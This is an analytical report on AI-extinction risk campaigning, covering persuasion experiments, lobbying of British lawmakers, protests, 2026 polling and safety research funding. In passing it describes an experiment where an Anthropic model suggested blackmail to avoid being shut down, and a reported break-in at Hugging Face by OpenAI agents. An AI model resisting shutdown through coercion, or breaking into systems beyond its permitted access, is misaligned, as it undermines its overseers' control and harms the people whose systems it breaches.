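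The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose 20 points, which exaggerates the change because the median could only move from one midpoint to another. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

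| How much people had heard of the argument before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments. The experts may also have already heard the arguments. Only two of them changed their answer, so the fall among experts may be due to chance. Across the whole group, the share who strongly agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

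The audience had chosen to come, and was far more worried than specialists even before the talk. In 2023, AI researchers answering a similar question that did not assume companies go unimpeded gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The study had no control group, and Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The surveys were anonymous, but people who have just listened to a speaker may still lean towards the answer he would like. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the study overstates the rise. It also can't show whether the newcomers still felt the same a month later.

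### Earlier tests of arguments and articles

A 2024 poll shows why a control group matters. Contributors to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gave each of about 500 Americans one of eleven short arguments and asked them to estimate the risk before and after. One argument, included as a control, was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and people rated it among the most compelling.

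Overall, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest did not change it. Some people evidently give a different number when asked again. The Harvard audience moved up far more often than down, so its shift was probably more than noise. An earlier, much smaller round of the AI Impacts poll listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate while 7 raised it. Campaigners who test their messages without counterarguments may therefore overestimate how well they work.

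The appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst of all. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of its website, opens with what "top experts say". But a reader of the poll noticed that the argument put the experts' estimate at around 5%. Many participants had started higher, so it was reasonable for them to lower their estimates. We can infer little from this result about an appeal to experts that leaves the number out. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing powerful tools or events moving too fast.

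In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested real media items, including a Vox article and a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings, on 500 American and Dutch people. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* reports that their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did. The study had the same weakness as the Harvard one, because everyone saw a warning and answered straight afterwards. Participants also said they trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels, where campaigners have since put much of their effort.

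### What a million views are worth

ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* sponsored by ControlAI got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported creators who agreed to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

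These campaigns can clearly attract attention, but view counts measure only how often a video was played. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1.8 million views come from 1.5 million people, and that 600,000 of them reach the part about AI risk. If half of those were already worried and the video persuades 2% of the rest, it changes 6,000 minds. If it persuades only 0.2%, it changes 600 minds with the same number of views.

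A video's view count sometimes depends mostly on its title. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic model suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from further down in the research paper. It then went on to reach 10 million views, though the new title presumably did not make its argument more convincing. A sponsored video may not persuade even its presenter. Hank Green, who made the paid *SciShow* episode, said that he takes all the viewpoints seriously but leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

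Letters to politicians are better evidence because they take some effort. ControlAI says more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States have used its website to send over 160,000 messages to their lawmakers. It is hard to know how many of these people found the website through the videos, or how many were already worried before they saw one.

### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024, with no contacts among them. García Martínez describes the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She or a colleague explained the risk to politicians in person, then asked them to sign a short public statement. The statement says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, and that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.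 Its signatories ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

When García Martínez showed a draft to staffers and members of Parliament (MPs), they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians have since done so. The first ten were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues and recruitment sped up. One politician interrupted a briefing to ask what he could do about the problem, since he could "go home very aware" and still not know. García Martínez now raises practical next steps earlier, in line with Witte's work on fear and efficacy.

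By May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, including 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff did this work, and nearly half of the politicians they briefed signed. lgonza and a co-author judge the campaign among the fastest of its kind in Britain. They disclose that they belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped found, and much of their data comes from ControlAI.

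Their comparison is less flattering to ControlAI if one counts only MPs. ControlAI had about 46 after 16 months, or three a month. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, recruited about seven a month in 2011, and Friends of the Earth collected roughly ten a month for its climate bill from 2005. Both had the advantage of a familiar issue, and the climate campaign mostly asked MPs for a signature, which was easy to give. ControlAI was slower than both, but its result is still impressive for three people campaigning on an unfamiliar issue.

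Signatories have since gone further. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence in Britain. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government declined. Bills of this kind rarely become law, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often propose them to raise awareness. In the same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced an American bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI and create a federal department, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

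ControlAI was only partly responsible for the change of mood in Westminster. García Martínez herself also cites the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the progress in AI that politicians could see around them.

### Protest

PauseAI, an international group that wants a moratorium on the most advanced AI, has relied more on street protests. About 300 people joined its London march in February 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that by November it could gather around 1,000 for a rally. On 5 December, hundreds more marched through London with the groups Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug against unregulated AI and new data centres.

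The American protests drew organisations from outside AI safety. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners for a walkout on 20 October, including a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. A wide coalition can bring more people, but it makes the turnout harder to interpret, because a headcount doesn't distinguish a nurse who fears for her job from an activist who fears extinction.

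These numbers are small for a danger that most people say worries them. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against nuclear weapons in New York in 1982. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab named five things a movement needs: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a good story, resources, and a political system open to change. In 2025 it thought people were still more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, and that no disaster had yet set off a movement.

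### Elites or the public

Meetings with legislators have produced the most visible results of these routes. Each signatory is a named person who can vote on a bill, and the campaign has led to debates and draft laws, though not yet to a law. ControlAI needed about two briefings for each new supporter. Its British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails probably helped more than this suggests, because García Martínez found that they made MPs more willing to listen. They also took little of ControlAI's staff time.

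The mass audience is huge, but there is the least evidence that reaching it has any effect. Few people marched, but those who did gave up an afternoon, which is more than a viewer or petition signer does. A march may also reach people who only see it on the news, though nobody seems to have measured that for AI.

There is a case that AI safety advocates should have kept appealing to elites instead of the public. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing to the opposing camps had polarised the field, so that policymakers now see AI safety as something either to embrace or to push back against. Nanotechnology safety research grew for years while few voters had heard of it, and a prominent public campaign could deprive AI safety research of similar quiet support. But the nanotechnology funding was also easy to cut. Campaigners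 for a ban have little choice but to seek public support, since donations alone can't secure one, while those who mainly want research money have more reason to keep talking to donors and officials.

### Objections to the bluntest messages

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Campaigners can reply that the median researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of disaster. That is an argument for taking precautions, but it is a much weaker claim than "everyone dies", and a reader of the book's cover would not guess how many researchers disagree.

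Others say such language is dangerous. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This doesn't show that the book caused the attack, and the book proposes an agreement between governments, which violence by individuals would make harder to reach. Still, a campaign that tells millions of people they are about to die should expect a few of them to be unstable, and has good reason to condemn violence clearly and often.

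The protests have also drawn mockery. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, dismissed the September protests as manufactured. T-shirts show that a protest was organised, but most protests are.

Campaigners defend bluntness mainly as a matter of honesty. Ladish found that strangers in bars and airports wanted to hear more when he told them, "I think we might all die". García Martínez says that a campaigner who softens the message for one listener will lose the trust of the next. However, people who agree to a conversation or a briefing are easier to interest than the general public, and extinction ranked last among the themes in both studies of campaign themes.

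A reader planning a similar project had a different complaint about the Existential Risk Observatory's approach, and did not want to measure success by how many people had "a new nightmare". A member of the Observatory answered that people have a right to know and can cope with the fear. Another reader suggested judging a campaign by whether people answer yes to "should we fund research to make AI systems safer?" Neither the Observatory's published results nor the tests at Harvard and by AI Impacts include answers to that question.

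## The security incident, the resignation and the polls of 2026

Campaigners had spent years asking people to imagine an AI system that escapes its makers' control. In July 2026 they gained a real but limited example when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The polls that followed showed that the public was worried, but much of the worry predated the break-in, and the worry had little effect on how people voted in November.

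### From July to September

The break-in got little attention at first outside the AI world. Sam Altman visited Congress in late July to preview a new model. When reporters asked whether Hugging Face had come up, the answer was "not really", according to notes quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI #179 Part 2*.

The September warnings were much more prominent. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading American companies to slow down together, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage.

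All this happened in about a week, so a mid-September poll can't show which event people were reacting to. Many respondents may also have first heard of the July break-in from the September coverage.

### Two rounds of focus groups

NPR's *5 takeaways from a year of listening to swing voters* (2026) drew on monthly focus groups run by Engagious, a messaging firm. Engagious also ran two rounds of dial tests on AI risk, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while listening to a script to show how they feel about each passage. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

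According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), Engagious' July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible, and the firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

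The final script began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then described the break-in, followed by catastrophic risks, and ended with proposed laws. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which campaigners describe everyday harms as signs of a wider problem. Engagious had expected current harms alone to make the larger ones believable, but found that the script also needed a real incident.

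It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the incident. Engagious also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with one that AI is dehumanising, which did better. The August script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have disarmed some sceptics. There was no control group, and the summary doesn't give the number of participants. If the groups were small, a few unusually stubborn conservatives in July could account for much of the difference.

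The summary doesn't name a client either. The script included calls for government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch" and stricter export controls on chips, so the client may well have been a group that wants such laws. Engagious also tested an optimistic script and judged many of its arguments weak, but supporters of AI might have written a better one.

Still, the main result makes sense. People who distrust technology executives have little reason to accept their predictions, whereas a break-in has already happened. Appeals to expert opinion also did worst in the 2024 AI Impacts poll.

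Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign that only wants regulation may therefore not need to persuade people about the risk of extinction. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

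### How the wording changed the answers

Two questions asked before the break-in help in judging the striking headlines from the September polls. In March, YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, as Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

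The first September result came from a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, conducted online from 13 to 15 September with a margin of error of 2.2 points and reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll published its results on 30 September.

| Poll | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology "will cause the end of the human race" | 41% |
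| The Argument, May–June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |

The September questions were easier to say yes to than the June ones, because people can be somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen without thinking it likely. The September wording would probably have drawn higher figures in June as well, so the percentages alone do not show that fear more than doubled over the summer.

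The word "terrified" in Landymore's headline is also too strong. In the Politico poll, 17% of respondents called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. These figures are still high for a danger that many people associate with films. But when Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

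Support for a halt depended on which alternatives a poll offered. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% of its respondents wanted companies to slow down while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Campaigners who cite only the 48% as support for a halt are counting some people who would have preferred a slowdown.

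There was more agreement on safety standards. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Because that wording mentions a drawback, it tests support better than the same poll's question about whether "guardrails" are important, to which 91% said yes. Support was lower when a question offered a competing option. In August, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% of respondents wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

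About half of respondents to Politico's poll thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74% of respondents to Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in those leaders. A person can reasonably hold both views, thinking that Altman is sincere about the danger but not wanting him in charge of it.

### Which changes are real

Few of the September questions have earlier results for comparison, but some other questions do, and the table shows the series that the pollsters themselves treat as repeats. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports the March figure in the first row and an 11-point rise since April 2025, from which the earlier figure is calculated. The other series come from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the Rutgers survey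 and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

| Question | Readings |
|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025, 52% in June 2026 |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19% in late 2024, 30% in August 2026 |
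| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023, 61% in 2026 |
| The same, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023, 44% in 2026 |

The Quinnipiac series is the most useful because it includes polls from shortly before and after the events. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could easily produce a difference of about 4 points between two of them. The 11-point rise up to March is therefore almost certainly real, and the 2-point fall since then is too small to mean anything. After a break-in, a resignation and a joint call for a slowdown, Americans were no more likely than in March to expect harm from AI in their daily lives. They may still have become more worried about extinction, but Quinnipiac's release includes no earlier figure for comparison.

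Pew's series rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, the year ChatGPT became famous and the pause letter and extinction statement appeared, and then hardly moved for three years. The rise from 50% to 52% in the past year is too small to distinguish from sampling error. The margin of error in June was 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so even if the previous year's survey was equally precise, the change would have to exceed about 2.5 points to be statistically significant. Pew conducted its latest survey before the break-in.

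The growth in anger is too large to be due to chance, though the Rutgers survey came before the September warnings. The 19-point rise among liberals is also too large, since chance would explain a difference of no more than about 8 points even if only 300 liberals had answered each time. However, two surveys three years apart can't show when the change happened, and the people who call themselves liberal in 2026 may differ from those who did in 2023.

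The best-known poll figure of the autumn was about the same as those from earlier in the year. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, conducted from 24 to 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". In February, 63% had said "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and YouGov (2026) found 65% at the start of June.

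Those earlier polls recorded many people as unsure, and the AP-NORC answers leave almost no room for them. Without the 16% who told Pew they weren't sure, the share saying "too quickly" would be

63 / (63 + 19 + 2) = 75%.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported another poll, from mid-September, in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Opinion had not necessarily softened by then, because unsure people who have to choose may settle on "about right". The form of a question can easily hide or create a change of ten points.

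### A wider gap between the parties

In the September Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Harris voters preferred a pause to continued development by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided on a pause, at 44% to 40%.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans may have grown during the year. At the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's late September poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said "too fast". The polls used different wording and methods, so the comparison is rough, but it fits YouGov's longer series, in which only liberals became more worried. It also fits the Rutgers survey, which found in late 2024 that 56% of Democrats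 and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Attitudes have since shifted along party lines.

In Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, balanced information divided people by their values before any politician had taken a position on the technology. Politicians have begun to take positions on AI. Trump opposed a slowdown in the same month that AI leaders asked for one, and some Republicans probably followed him. Others may have cared more about competition with China, which Republicans in the AP-NORC poll rated as more important than Democrats did.

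Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported in mid-September that voters trusted Republicans slightly more on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll two weeks later, about four in ten adults trusted neither party, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped to deal with AI. Most Democrats and most Republicans also agreed that the government should keep AI under human control and protect workers. Campaigners who want support from both parties can still build on this agreement, though there is probably less of it on a pause than on safety standards.

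### What moved votes in November

Before the break-in, voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction were only slightly more likely than other voters to rank it as a top issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI, only about 2% thought it likely and ranked AI. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes these figures inexact, but the difference is still smaller than one would expect from a belief that humanity will probably die out.

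Voters can worry about an issue without making it a priority, so the headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. In a Fox News poll, concern about AI had risen but remained well below concern about inflation, healthcare and the price of petrol. Some voters may also never have thought through the answer they gave about extinction.

Fears about superintelligent AI don't seem to have swayed the 2026 midterm elections. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and suggested that such fears could affect the result. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, who said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's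 votes.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in its exit polls said AI data centres were a major factor. This seems to contradict Cygnal's 1%, but the two results are compatible if the exit poll asked about data centres directly, since a voter can have many major factors. Cygnal's figure is closer to a measure of salience. CBS also found that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, but they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

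Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives the backlash more credit. Democrats won control of Congress, and political groups that favoured faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI, since Greg Abbott in Texas and Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres before election day, but only Shapiro won.

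*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that two rival AI groups spent more than $50 million on nearly 50 races, yet their advertisements largely avoided AI. The groups presumably thought other subjects would win more votes. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, was among those who did campaign on AI. He called it the most important issue and wanted to ban superintelligence, but he tied the subject to jobs and the cost of living.

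In local ballots, by contrast, the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 contests about data centres and related development. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Voters on a ballot measure consider one question, as poll respondents do, so an opinion can win even if hardly anyone ranks the issue first. In an election between candidates, AI competes with every other issue. This suggests that campaigners could gain more from a direct vote on AI policy than from trying to make AI the deciding issue in an election, though nobody held such a vote on AI safety.

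### Events, campaigns and timing

The dates only partly support the idea that the break-in and the resignation achieved what years of campaigning had not. Quinnipiac's one clear rise was complete by March, four months before the break-in, much as most of the growth in worry about nuclear war in 1983 came before *The Day After*. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults. Jobs, electricity bills and everyday experience with chatbots could all have contributed, along with the campaigns.

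The timing looks better for September. Politico's interviewers began work within about a week of the resignation, so respondents had recent warnings to react to. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in a week of similar warnings. But without earlier answers to the same question, these polls can't show how much the warnings added to existing worry.

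Events and campaigns also partly overlap as explanations. An incident that hardly anyone has heard of cannot change public opinion by itself, and most of Engagious's participants learned about the break-in from a script designed to persuade them. Coxon's resignation was both an event and a warning to the public. Most plausibly, the break-in gave campaigners better evidence, and the warnings in September brought it to a much larger audience. Pollsters could test this by first asking people whether they had heard of the break-in and then asking about the risk, although people who follow AI news were probably more worried to begin with.

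It is also unclear whether the worry has lasted, because no pollster appears to have repeated the September questions about human survival. Interest in nuclear war faded within several weeks of *The Day After*, and worry about AI may have faded as quickly. Cygnal's figure doesn't settle the question, because millions of people could still be worried about AI even if only 1% cite it as a reason to vote.

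### Whether extinction still fails to persuade

Extinction came last as a campaign theme in the two studies from October 2025 and March 2026. One likely reason is that people did not believe the threat, and by August campaigners could cite the security incident in response. The incident also weakens the objection that AI is "not a threat yet", which many Americans raised against the extinction statement in 2023. Worry about the end of humanity is well above its 2023 level, at least among liberals.

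The AP-NORC poll is weak evidence that the gap between themes is smaller than the rankings implied. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But people could rate both highly in that poll, whereas they had to choose in the American message test, and "human control" is a much milder phrase than "extinction". The same people might still have chosen a message about jobs in that test.

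There are good reasons not to discard the older results. Engagious brought up catastrophe only after jobs, children and the break-in, so its success doesn't show that opening with extinction works. Quinnipiac's respondents still worried more about human misuse than about autonomous AI, and the only AI question that voters settled decisively in November was about data centres. Social Change Lab could test fairly cheaply whether the break-in changes how people respond to the text about extinction, by repeating its British trial with an extra group that reads a short account of the break-in first.

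## Whether urgency brings money to AI safety research

Few voters ranked AI among their priorities in November 2026. But ministers, companies and a few rich donors set research budgets, so a warning can bring in money without changing public opinion. The first open competition for AI safety grants followed a letter with almost no alarm in it.

### A calm letter and $10 million

That letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories wrote that AI might help end disease and poverty, and that researchers should learn how to get such benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They did not mention extinction or say when advanced AI might arrive. They called the research timely and asked only for more research. An attached document listed projects that researchers could start at once.

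The mild wording made it possible for people who agreed on little else to sign. Signers included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and later became a prominent critic of extinction warnings.

Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". That was probably only part of his reason. CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, described Musk as one of its advisers and noted that the gift followed his attendance at the institute's conference on the future of AI. He was presumably worried about the threat already. The letter showed him that respected researchers thought there was useful work to do, which research on fear appeals calls response efficacy, and the conference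 brought him together with people who could organise that work.

According to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants and 37 won a total of about $7 million, or about $190,000 each on average. Some of the money funded work on AI's economic effects, autonomous weapons and policy rather than technical safety research. Max Tegmark, who campaigned a decade later to prohibit superintelligence, said at the time that the *Terminator* scenario was dangerous mainly because it distracted from real issues.

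The foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid for about a sixth of these grants. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that its staff had followed the applications closely and found that the $6 million available from Musk's gift would leave good proposals unfunded, so they added $1,186,000. They also wanted academics who applied to come away willing to work on AI safety again. They had a relaxed timeline, thinking it plausible that AI would match people at a wide range of tasks "sometime this century".

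The foundation acknowledged that the research might turn out to be useless. It also acknowledged that advice to keep bids under $100,000 may have driven away strong applicants, and that deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, was under-represented among the winners. Its staff had friends, former colleagues and a housemate among the people and groups involved. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was one of the advisers who reviewed the proposals.

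So a small circle of people persuaded one another, with little public involvement. This single case, with an unusually rich and willing donor, doesn't show that calm messages raise more money than urgent ones. The signatories' request probably mattered as much as their tone. They asked only for research, whereas the 2023 pause letter listed research funding among many other requests and the 2025 statement on superintelligence didn't mention it.

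### Britain's £100 million changes purpose

It is unclear whether urgent warnings led Britain to fund its Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers announced £100 million for it in April 2023, but they had first mentioned the taskforce in a policy review in March, before the pause letter appeared. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gives mostly economic reasons for the funding: higher productivity, better public services and less dependence on foreign technology. It includes safety largely because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they could not trust. The money was to be spent on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services.

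By 18 June, less than three weeks after the extinction statement, the emphasis had shifted to safety. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes a taskforce that "will lead vital AI safety research", with the same £100 million. In April, Hogarth, an investor, had argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI". The warnings may well have changed the taskforce's purpose, but they did not create its budget.

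In October, Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute. He quoted the extinction statement in the announcement, according to the Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023), which suggests that the warning influenced him. In the same speech, however, he said that the risks were nothing to lose sleep over, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. A week later, the institute put the taskforce "on a permanent footing", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

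This permanence is probably the most valuable thing the 2023 warnings helped bring about for research. The British government's white paper on AI in March 2023 had dismissed existential risk as improbable. Prominent scientists, three chief executives and an investor then told ministers otherwise, and by November the government had an institution with staff and a budget line. Sunak's ministers did not cite public demand as a reason for these changes.

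### A flat budget, then £120 million more

The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, did not keep growing as warnings multiplied. In plans published on 30 October 2025, Britain's science ministry gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the next four years, with the stated aim of maintaining current operations (DSIT, 2025). A fixed £60 million buys less each year as prices rise. The Future of Life Institute had launched its statement on superintelligence only eight days earlier, too late to affect a four-year plan, but ministers had by then heard two and a half years of other warnings.

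A year later the government found more money.

| Announced | Sum | Main purpose given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | Growth, public services, British capability in safe AI |
| June 2023 | The same £100 million | Safety research before an international summit, alongside AI's opportunities |
| October 2025 | £240 million over four years | Maintaining the institute's current operations |
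| October 2026 | A further £120 million | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |

The last row comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The new money would raise the institute's annual budget by half if spread over the four years of the earlier plan, or triple it if spent in one year.

The UK's funding package is the best example so far of alarm followed by new money for research. It came after the break-in at Hugging Face and September's warnings. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the break-in (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to concern over security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

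The warnings may not explain the whole package. Onwurah asked about reporting rules, safety tests and whether voluntary promises were enough, but did not ask for more research. The Treasury justified the package by saying that the economy could gain from AI only if infrastructure and businesses could withstand attacks. The package also paid for a biosecurity laboratory, chip design and investment in British AI companies, so a government that only wanted a larger AI industry might have announced much of it without the warnings.

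The government may also have funded research because that was easier than agreeing to a ban. It refused to support the bill to ban superintelligence that more than 70 parliamentarians wanted. A grant upsets no company, and ministers can point to it when someone asks what they are doing. If so, campaigners for a ban could end up raising money for research they did not ask for, and some of them would see it as a poor substitute for a ban.

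On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, warned that AI might soon be able to develop itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that he had spoken to the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI laboratories in the preceding days. The Budget came a month earlier, so those conversations cannot explain it, but they show whom he listens to. The statement also mentions £500 million from the Budget for testing advanced AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Most of that sum is not for safety research, and it probably includes the institute's £120 million.

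### Companies and private donors

The institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, gets some of its money from the companies whose systems those researchers study. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million in the first round, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

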